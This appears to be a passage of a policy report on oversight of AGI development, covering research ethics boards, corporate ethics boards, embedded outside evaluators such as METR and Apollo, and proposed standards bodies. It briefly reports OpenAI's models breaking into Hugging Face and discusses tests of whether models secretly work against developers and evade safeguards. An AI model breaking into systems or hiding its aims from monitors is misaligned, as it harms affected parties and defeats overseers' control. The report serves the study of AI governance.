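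Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed these ideas in their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) and thought Wilson's was possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI so far. They also reported a problem that Ben Goertzel, who develops AGI systems, and Joel Pitt had raised in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik" convinced the public that AGI was possible, and developers might then finish building it before diplomats could agree on a treaty. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill 20 days after OpenAI released a model that OpenAI's president considers AGI.

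### The model they borrowed

The committee Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind is the institutional review board, or IRB. In 1972, the Associated Press revealed that the US Public Health Service had withheld treatment for 40 years from hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required review boards at institutions that received federal money for research on people. The current federal regulations, which most agencies share, are called the Common Rule.

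An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and can later suspend it if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. A university president can block a study that the board has approved but cannot allow one that it has rejected.

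The boards' formal enforcement power is greater than Yampolskiy and Fox suggest when they call it limited, because the government can cut off research funding. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. The university's board had approved the study, so the case also shows that approval does not make research safe.

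Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, note complaints that IRBs are bureaucratic and inefficient, and evidence that different boards reach very different decisions. Surveys nevertheless suggest that people generally consider the boards useful and necessary. The inconsistency is a bad sign for AGI review, since IRBs have had decades of practice with a fairly well-defined kind of harm.

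A dispute in computer networking shows what can happen when reviewers lack agreed standards. In 2015, researchers submitted a paper on internet censorship to SIGCOMM, a leading conference. They had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test which websites were accessible, without those people's knowledge or consent. After long debates, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical problem. Researchers disagree even more about whether AGI threatens anyone, and a board made up entirely of AI experts would be divided in the same way. Many of these experts also work for the companies under review or hope to. The Common Rule's requirement that a board include an outsider and a non-scientist would be worth copying.

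### Who is the subject?

In a drug trial, a review board protects volunteers who have agreed to take part. AGI would put everyone at risk, and giving each person a veto is unworkable. If the AI could suffer, it would also be a research subject, but nobody could ask for its consent before building it.

Without individual consent, a board would have to rely on its other main task, comparing risks with benefits. The Common Rule is a poor fit here too, because it tells boards to leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* explains that people generally read this clause as telling IRBs not to review risks to society. The limit makes sense because almost any discovery could eventually hurt someone, and a hospital committee with power over all such harms could block a study over dislike of the policies that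 might follow. But for AGI, the clause excludes nearly everything that worries Yampolskiy and Fox. A conventional IRB could approve the training of a dangerous model after checking only that the volunteers who rated its answers had signed consent forms.

Biology has a closer precedent in the institutional biosafety committee, which grew out of the rules scientists drew up at the 1975 Asilomar conference. These committees review work with recombinant DNA and ask what would happen if an organism escaped. At least two members must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The committees can match an organism's known risk group to a standard level of containment, but nobody has an equivalent list for AI systems that do not exist yet.

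Even ordinary ethics review is patchy in AI research. McKee (2023) estimated in *Human Participants in AI Research* that about 9 per cent of papers at two major AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, collected new data from people. Only about a quarter of those papers reported an independent ethical review (54 per cent at NeurIPS and 10 per cent at AAAI). The estimates are rough, because McKee used a language model to read the papers and some authors may have had a review without mentioning it. Researchers disagree about whether the online workers who label training data count as research subjects. If they do, review boards would gain some authority over how companies build large models, but only to protect the workers.

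### Research outside the university

The Common Rule covers research that the federal government conducts or funds. The Food and Drug Administration also requires review boards for trials of new medicines, including trials that drug companies fund themselves. Neither requirement applies to an AI company that pays for its own training runs and does not develop medicines. Even if the Common Rule covered privately funded work, a company that trains a model to sell and publishes nothing about its methods could fairly argue that it is not doing research, which the rule defines as work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

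For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would change what they wrote. Two of the three researchers were at Cornell University when they did the work, but Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. After public complaints, the journal added an expression of concern, in which it acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

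Companies can choose to do more. According to Stanford University, Microsoft's research ethics programme includes risks to society in its definition of "human subjects". But a company that reviews its own research can also change the rules of the review. An AGI review board could bind an unwilling company only if a legislature gave it powers like those Posner had in mind.

### A language model in 2018

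Suppose a board like the one Yampolskiy and Fox describe had existed in 2018, and a team had asked it for permission to train a neural network to predict the next word in a text. The network would have 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and would be trained on text from about 8 million web pages. This appears to be narrow AI, similar to a spellchecker.

OpenAI built such a model and announced it in February 2019 as GPT-2. Without specific training for these tasks, it could answer some questions, summarise articles and translate a little, though often badly. OpenAI at first withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce disinformation, then released it in November. The next version, GPT-3, had more than 100 times as many parameters. Later models in the same line led to GPT-6 Astra, so in hindsight the 2018 project was a step towards Astra, however that model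 is classified.

The board could have judged the proposal by its purpose. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, committed the company to AGI, so the project would have failed that test. But a university group could have submitted the same plan to improve translation, and the board would have approved it. Researchers could therefore have avoided restrictions simply by not mentioning AGI.

If the board had looked at the method instead, it would have had to treat Google's BERT the same way. BERT was also trained on large amounts of text in 2018, and Google used it the following year to improve how its search engine interpreted queries. Both models were based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper about machine translation. That paper probably contributed more to today's general systems than most projects whose leaders said they were building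 AGI.

Yampolskiy and Fox ask whether research "may potentially lead" to AGI. Literally, this covers GPT-2, BERT, the translation paper and much of the work on faster chips. A board could reasonably require a higher probability, but in 2018 most experts would have given this model very little chance of leading to AGI. They had no test that could have shown otherwise, because nobody had yet seen how its abilities would change at 100 times the size.

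Goertzel and Pitt objected in 2012 that no clear boundary separates narrow AI from AGI, so regulators who wanted to stop AGI would have to interfere with a great deal of commercially useful software. The lack of a clear boundary doesn't rule out regulation by itself. Speed limits work even though no clear boundary separates safe driving from dangerous driving. But police can measure speed, while a review board would have to predict where a line of research would lead over several years.

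Even a very good board would make many mistakes, because dangerous projects would be rare. If a board read 10,000 proposals a year, 10 of which really would lead to AGI, and classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones. Roughly 50 harmless teams would face restrictions for every dangerous one, and a dangerous project would get through about every two years. This is a reason to start with light supervision, since a ban would mostly affect people who had done nothing risky.

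The board could also review a project in stages. IRBs check on riskier studies at least once a year. An AGI board could have let the 2018 team train its model on condition that the team came back before building one ten times larger, or if the model showed abilities the team had not predicted. GPT-2 would have gone ahead, and GPT-3 would have needed a second hearing, with GPT-2's unexpected translations as evidence. Nobody would have to foresee AGI for this rule to work, but the team would have to report surprises honestly and test for abilities it has no commercial reason to look for.

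Most drafters in 2026 use a compute threshold instead of sorting research by subject. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's framework, so the rule would have covered neither it nor GPT-2. That looks right, since neither model did catastrophic harm. But the threshold applies to large projects once a method has proved worth spending money on. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to identify dangerous lines of research at the proposal stage, which the threshold does not do.

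### Paying for safe research instead

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that the government should fund research into safe AGI instead of trying to restrict dangerous research. One reason was his fear that rivals abroad would not hold back. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists, like those that award medical grants in the United States, would choose projects that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. The programme could start small.

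A funding panel's mistakes do less harm than those of a board that can ban research. If the panel supports a useless project, the public loses only the grant, and the panel has to classify only the work it is asked to fund. But it can't stop a reckless company that already has money. Yampolskiy and Fox also want to encourage safety research, so a government could adopt both proposals.

McGinnis's panels would still face a smaller version of the sorting problem, because safety research can make AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly to make AI do what people want. By 2022, OpenAI had used the method to train a small language model whose answers people preferred to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.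 A panel in 2017 would have had good reason to fund this work as safety research, and the grant would also have sped up the industry.

### Stanford's review

The closest thing to a working AGI review board has been Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, though it covers AI research of every kind. In spring 2020, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) began to require this review before releasing grant money to researchers. In the first year, HAI sent 41 proposals through it, for both large grants and small seed grants.

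Applicants describe the main risks their project poses to society and say what they will do about them. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to a panel of faculty members from several disciplines. The panel comments on the risks over one or two weeks, and may point out a danger the team has missed or suggest people to consult. The researchers reply in writing, often with new commitments, and the panel sends HAI its recommendation. The review covers everyone who wants the funding, so it reaches researchers who would never have volunteered for it. It happens early, when the researchers can still change the design.

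After the first year, all 26 researchers surveyed were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their research. With so small a sample, the true share could be well under half; Stanford University gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent.

These answers are also the researchers' own opinions. "Influenced" could mean that a team dropped a dangerous feature or that it added a paragraph about bias. Some respondents may have wanted to please a panel they would face again in the next round of grants. The survey did not compare them with similar teams that had no review, and nobody measured whether the finished projects did less harm. All the respondents were willing to continue, which shows that they found the process tolerable, and that matters for a new institution. A board that banned projects probably would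 not get the same result.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder that had asked for advice on research ethics. Bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. Loss of human control over AI was not among the seven common risks listed in the letter.

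One case did involve a possible weapon. A team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while filling in the form they realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate and came back for more help, so the review's staff began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is encouraging for Yampolskiy and Fox's purposes, because the form led scientists to notice a serious danger in their own work before they had built anything.

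The panel's power is harder to judge. If it thinks a project's benefits do not justify its risks, it explains why to the researchers and tells the funder, but the letter gives no example of a project that lost its funding. The average proposal was worth about $420,000, which at $2 an hour for each chip would pay for about two hours on the 100,000 chips that OpenAI probably used to train Astra. Companies with that many chips do not apply to HAI for grants.

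The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* listed the review's recommendations among the criteria for choosing winners. On paper, this makes the review stronger than it was in 2020, because a bad report can now hurt a team's chance of winning. In 2020, the panel saw only projects that HAI had already decided to fund. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, with a deadline of 18 August 2026, again required both a scientific review and an ethics and society review.

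### The NeurIPS requirement

Also in 2020, NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, told authors to include a section on the possible consequences of their research for society, good and bad. Authors of very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. The requirement applied much more widely than the Stanford review, since companies also publish at NeurIPS. However, the conference did not reject papers solely because of what the section contained.

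Reviewers could flag a paper as ethically worrying, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the advisers received 13 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted in 2020. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact section or removed problematic data.

Prunkl and colleagues doubted that most authors could write useful statements without help. They cited an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they felt "out of their depth". The few who did better had brought in specialists from other fields, and Stanford's panel provides this kind of help.

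The GPT-3 paper went through the NeurIPS process. It included a long and fairly candid section on misuse, bias and energy use, and won one of the conference's awards in December 2020. But OpenAI had finished training the model before it submitted the paper, and had been selling access to it since June. If the reviewers had found the risks unacceptable, they could only have rejected the paper.

In 2021, NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section. Authors now fill in a checklist with many questions about methods and data, where they also state whether they have discussed possible harm to society. They may answer no if they explain why. Ethics reviewers still examine papers that others flag, and the conference has since added a code of ethics. All of this happens after the authors have done the research.

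## Ethics boards and outside evaluators in AI companies

University panels and conference reviewers cannot stop a company that pays for its own training runs. Some AI companies have set up their own boards to advise or decide on the risks of their work. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside researchers examine that work from inside the company.

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out five choices a company has to make about its board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. They examine how each choice affects the board's ability to reduce risk. To make AGI work wait for review, a board needs the ability to stop a project that the company wants to continue.

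### What lets a board stop a project

Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities for an ethics board: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping with risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles and protecting whistleblowers. Only overseeing releases would let the board hold up a project directly, and by then the model already exists. A board that advises the directors can speak up earlier, for instance by asking for more safety research before the next increase in capabilities, but the directors can ignore it.

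An ethics board's legal structure determines whether the company has to follow its decisions. An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask and hear about problems early. But managers can dissolve it, and members who oppose a launch put their own careers at risk. An external board is a separate legal entity, and the company can commit by contract to follow its decisions. The worst legal consequence of breaking that commitment is liability under the contract, which a company that expected to earn billions from a model might decide to accept.

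Schuett and colleagues found only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the board's members. The members can order Meta to restore a deleted post, but they have no say over which models Meta trains.

Membership affects a board's independence and how much it knows. If the company appoints every new member, it can gradually change the board's direction, so Schuett and colleagues prefer boards that choose their own successors. They would also forbid a company to remove members because of their decisions. Part-time members depend heavily on what managers tell them. At Axon, which makes Tasers, the ethics board had only two official meetings a year. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and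 nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The board had no formal power to stop the project, but the resignations led Axon to put it on hold.

Voting rules can also decide the outcome. A high threshold makes a board less likely to act. If a ten-member board needs a two-thirds majority, or seven votes, any four members can prevent it from acting. This lets a release through if releases go ahead unless the board objects, but stops it if releases need the board's approval. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

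Finally, a board needs money, staff and computing power that the company cannot withdraw, or its members will have to judge a model from the company's own tests. Meta committed $130 million to the trust behind its Oversight Board in 2019, before the board had decided any cases. This made it harder for Meta to punish the members for an unwelcome ruling.

An ethics board or outside evaluator can be tested for independence, access and power to halt. It is independent if the company cannot choose its members, cut off their funding or suppress their findings. It has access if its members can examine the models and data and question the staff they consider relevant, not just those the company selects. It has power to halt if the company must stop when it objects and nobody inside the company can overrule it.

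### Google and DeepMind

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members, and there is no public record of the board ruling on anything. Press reports in 2019 described a contract, signed before the sale, under which an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, a far greater power than delaying a release. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot check how the board would make decisions or whether Google could change the terms. In 2021, Google reportedly ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence.

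DeepMind also had an internal committee that oversaw its human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues say it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its members would have had good access to information, but they appear to have been employees, so the committee was not independent.

In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight outside members. Google planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. The council could advise but not block anything. Employees petitioned against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at the way Google had set up the council. Google closed the council about a week after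 announcing it, before its first meeting.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that better appointments might have saved the council, but it would still have had no power. The company closed it within a week over bad publicity and could also have closed it over an unfavorable finding.

### OpenAI's directors

In 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power than any ethics board. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

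The evidence is mixed on whether Altman was dismissed over safety and reinstated because of money, as people often say. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) reports that he had clashed with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, over how quickly to develop products and how to limit their harms. In March 2024, however, OpenAI said that an outside law firm had found a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. The directors had not ordered anyone to stop training or releasing a model.

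The episode is the best test so far of whether a board's formal power holds when staff and investors resist, and it did not hold. A board that tried to stop a profitable project would probably face similar resistance, though it might do better if it explained its reasons more fully than these directors did. The board also had poor access to information. Toner later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

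In May 2024, OpenAI created a safety and security committee of three outside directors and six employees. One of the employees was Altman, so he would help review his own decisions. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had started training its latest model, so the committee could not have reviewed that training run before it began.

After the committee's first review, which took 90 days, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Altman left the committee. The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza "indipendente"* pointed out that the committee's members also sat on OpenAI's full board, which made its independence unclear.

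OpenAI went further in October 2025, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose acceptance it needed for its corporate restructuring. Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the new company's. On paper, this is one of the strongest halting powers any AI company has accepted, though it applies to releases and would not by itself prevent a training run. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders cannot judge how it uses that power.

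### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to avoid the problem by giving people with no financial stake a say in who runs the company. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023, own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority.

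The trustees are more independent than OpenAI's first safety committee, and Anthropic must notify them before taking certain major steps. But they cannot cancel a training run themselves. To stop one, they would need to elect directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, and those directors could face the same revolt that OpenAI's board faced. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large in its 2023 description of the trust.

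There is little record of how the trustees have used this influence. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its pledge to pause. The trustees did not stop the change, but they may have agreed with it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that companies review one another's models but did not commit xAI to outside evaluators.

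Earlier outside tests had been much more limited. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. METR wrote a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Evaluators with limited access still sometimes criticized the company's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about overall risk.

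Anthropic announced the new arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The exclusion of architecture is the most troubling, because a model designed to reason in a form that people cannot read would be much harder to monitor.

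METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions within narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

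According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR is fairly independent financially. It relies on donations and refuses payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models, and it uses some of this access for its other research. Anthropic still decided which organisation to admit.

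By early December, the embedded team had apparently not published an assessment. METR had released two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that project had begun well before the embedding programme and was separate from it. The reports are still the best available evidence of what deeper access can achieve.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An outsider with only the released models could hardly have ruled that out. METR warned that the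 speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and its researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contradicted the company more directly. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. It also thought Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's research was accelerating. METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to go public, which is good evidence that METR's researchers were free to reach unwelcome conclusions.

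Readers cannot check those conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. Both reasons may be true, but they can also justify almost any redaction in a report on the speed of AI progress. METR's right to describe what Anthropic removed is therefore valuable, though it does not replace the evidence.

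METR can examine and publish, but its agreement gives it no power to stop anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would make that judgment. He announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run in the same essay, 25 days after METR's reports. The reports may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not prove it. Amodei also wants legislation requiring embedded evaluators at other companies.

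### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. All four have relevant expertise, but their assignments differ greatly.

| Organisation | What it will examine first | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
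| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

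In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. The four assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. This is far more access than an API provides, but unlike employees, the assessors leave after six weeks.

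OpenAI's control over people may matter more than its control over files. OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessment team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

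Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Because they were dismissed, the three are not neutral witnesses, but the published terms support their main complaint.

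Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI train models, which is useful for safety but closer to consulting than to inspection. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an inspector that might later sell itself to the company it inspects has a conflict of interest.

### A standards body and a White House accord

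Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models in July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

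The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and that most of the money would come from the industry. Industry funding need not make the body dependent. Brokers also pay for FINRA, but federal law requires most of them to belong to it, so they cannot stop paying when they dislike a decision. FINRA can also fine them or expel them from the business. Hassabis's body would have neither mandatory membership nor these powers in its voluntary stage.

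Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. This is the closest his plan comes to stopping development before a model exists, since the ordinary review happens just before release. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, he would exempt models from startups and universities unless they reached the frontier, which addresses the charge that large companies want rules to hold back smaller ones. Large companies might still come to control the body, and that risk would depend heavily on who appointed the board.

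On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a less demanding agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

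A board committee might have the power to delay releases, like OpenAI's, or lack it, like Google's council. Outside auditors vary just as widely in value. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded by restricting the other work that auditors may do for their clients and creating a public board to inspect auditors. No such law supports the AI accord. OpenAI says its four assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, so for now a company can negotiate the terms of its own inspection and count the result as compliance.

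### Who should choose the examiners?

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the development of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, objects to this whole approach. She argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones assessing its risks and deciding how much risk society should accept. She asks who would select Amodei's embedded evaluators and suspects that his proposals may be meant to prevent government regulation. She also thinks that a body like the one Hassabis wants would give companies too much influence over its operation and finances. She notes that Hassabis has since stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to work on such questions, but this does not change who would pay for the body.

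An experiment on factory pollution supports her concern about selection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An auditor's reading can be checked by measuring the smoke again, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check an evaluator's judgement about AGI. Dishonest evaluators are therefore harder to catch, which makes it more important that evaluators are honest.

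The usual reply is that outsiders lack the knowledge and access to judge frontier AI. McCandlish points out that most of the research happens inside the companies, so people elsewhere cannot easily tell even how fast it is moving. Outside investigators struggled in August 2026, when two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

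This is a good argument for placing examiners inside companies for a long time, but it does not show that companies should choose them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but banks do not select those examiners, and supervisors can order a bank to change what it is doing. Even with both safeguards, supervision can fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. Its examiners knew about the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

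The shortage of expertise is a harder problem for Ramos, and she acknowledges it. Governments would need far more skilled staff to assess a frontier model within the 30 days envisaged in Trump's June order, so she wants public investment in an independent institution that could do the work. Until that institution exists, any government appointing examiners would have to hire from the small group of people who now work for METR, Apollo and the AI companies.

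## Impact assessment of a system that does not yet exist

An impact assessment is a written forecast of the effects of a project and its alternatives, made before the decision to proceed. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI examine models and practices that already exist, but someone assessing an AGI project before training would have only a plan to examine.

A company worried that its next model could be used for hacking might commission a capability test, an audit, a safety case or an impact assessment. In a capability test, staff give the model hacking tasks and record which ones it completes. They need a model to test, so they cannot start before training does. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies typically schedule such tests during training and before and after deployment. In an audit, an examiner checks the company's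 conduct against a standard, such as whether it restricted access to the model as its own security rules require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In an impact assessment, by contrast, the assessor has to leave the conclusion open and compare the likely damage from hacking with the model's benefits and with what would happen if the company trained a weaker model or none.

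### The steps of an environmental assessment

The United States has required environmental impact assessments since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act took effect, and most other countries have adopted something similar. In the American procedure, the trigger is a "major federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Building a dam counts, and so can permitting a private company to build one. If an agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it writes a shorter assessment first, and it can often avoid the full study by making the project less harmful. A company that trains a model on its own chips needs no federal permit for the training, so the Act does not apply. An AGI law would need its own trigger, such as a compute threshold.

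The agency then decides what the study will cover. In 2025 the Supreme Court heard a case about a planned 88-mile railway in Utah, meant mainly to carry crude oil. It ruled that the agency reviewing the railway did not have to study the extra drilling and refining it might encourage, because those were separate projects that the agency did not regulate. A similar rule for AI would leave out most of what people fear about AGI, because those fears involve later models and what other people do with them. Without such a limit, though, the people writing the study would have to forecast the whole economy.

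Next, the agency compares the project with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. Since 2023 the Act has also required agencies to analyse any environmental harm that doing nothing would cause. For a training run, the alternatives might be a smaller model, a system built for one task, the same run a year later, or no run at all. Deaths that AGI might have prevented would count here as a harm of waiting. A company writing its own assessment would be tempted to choose an alternative that makes its project look good, such as a less careful rival building the same system.

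The agency must invite public comments when it announces a full study. General regulations also used to require agencies to publish a draft for comment, but the government withdrew them in 2025, and several agencies have since made that step optional. Outside comments can expose errors the agency missed. Publishing a draft about a frontier model would be awkward, though, because a useful draft would describe training methods that competitors want to copy and security weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

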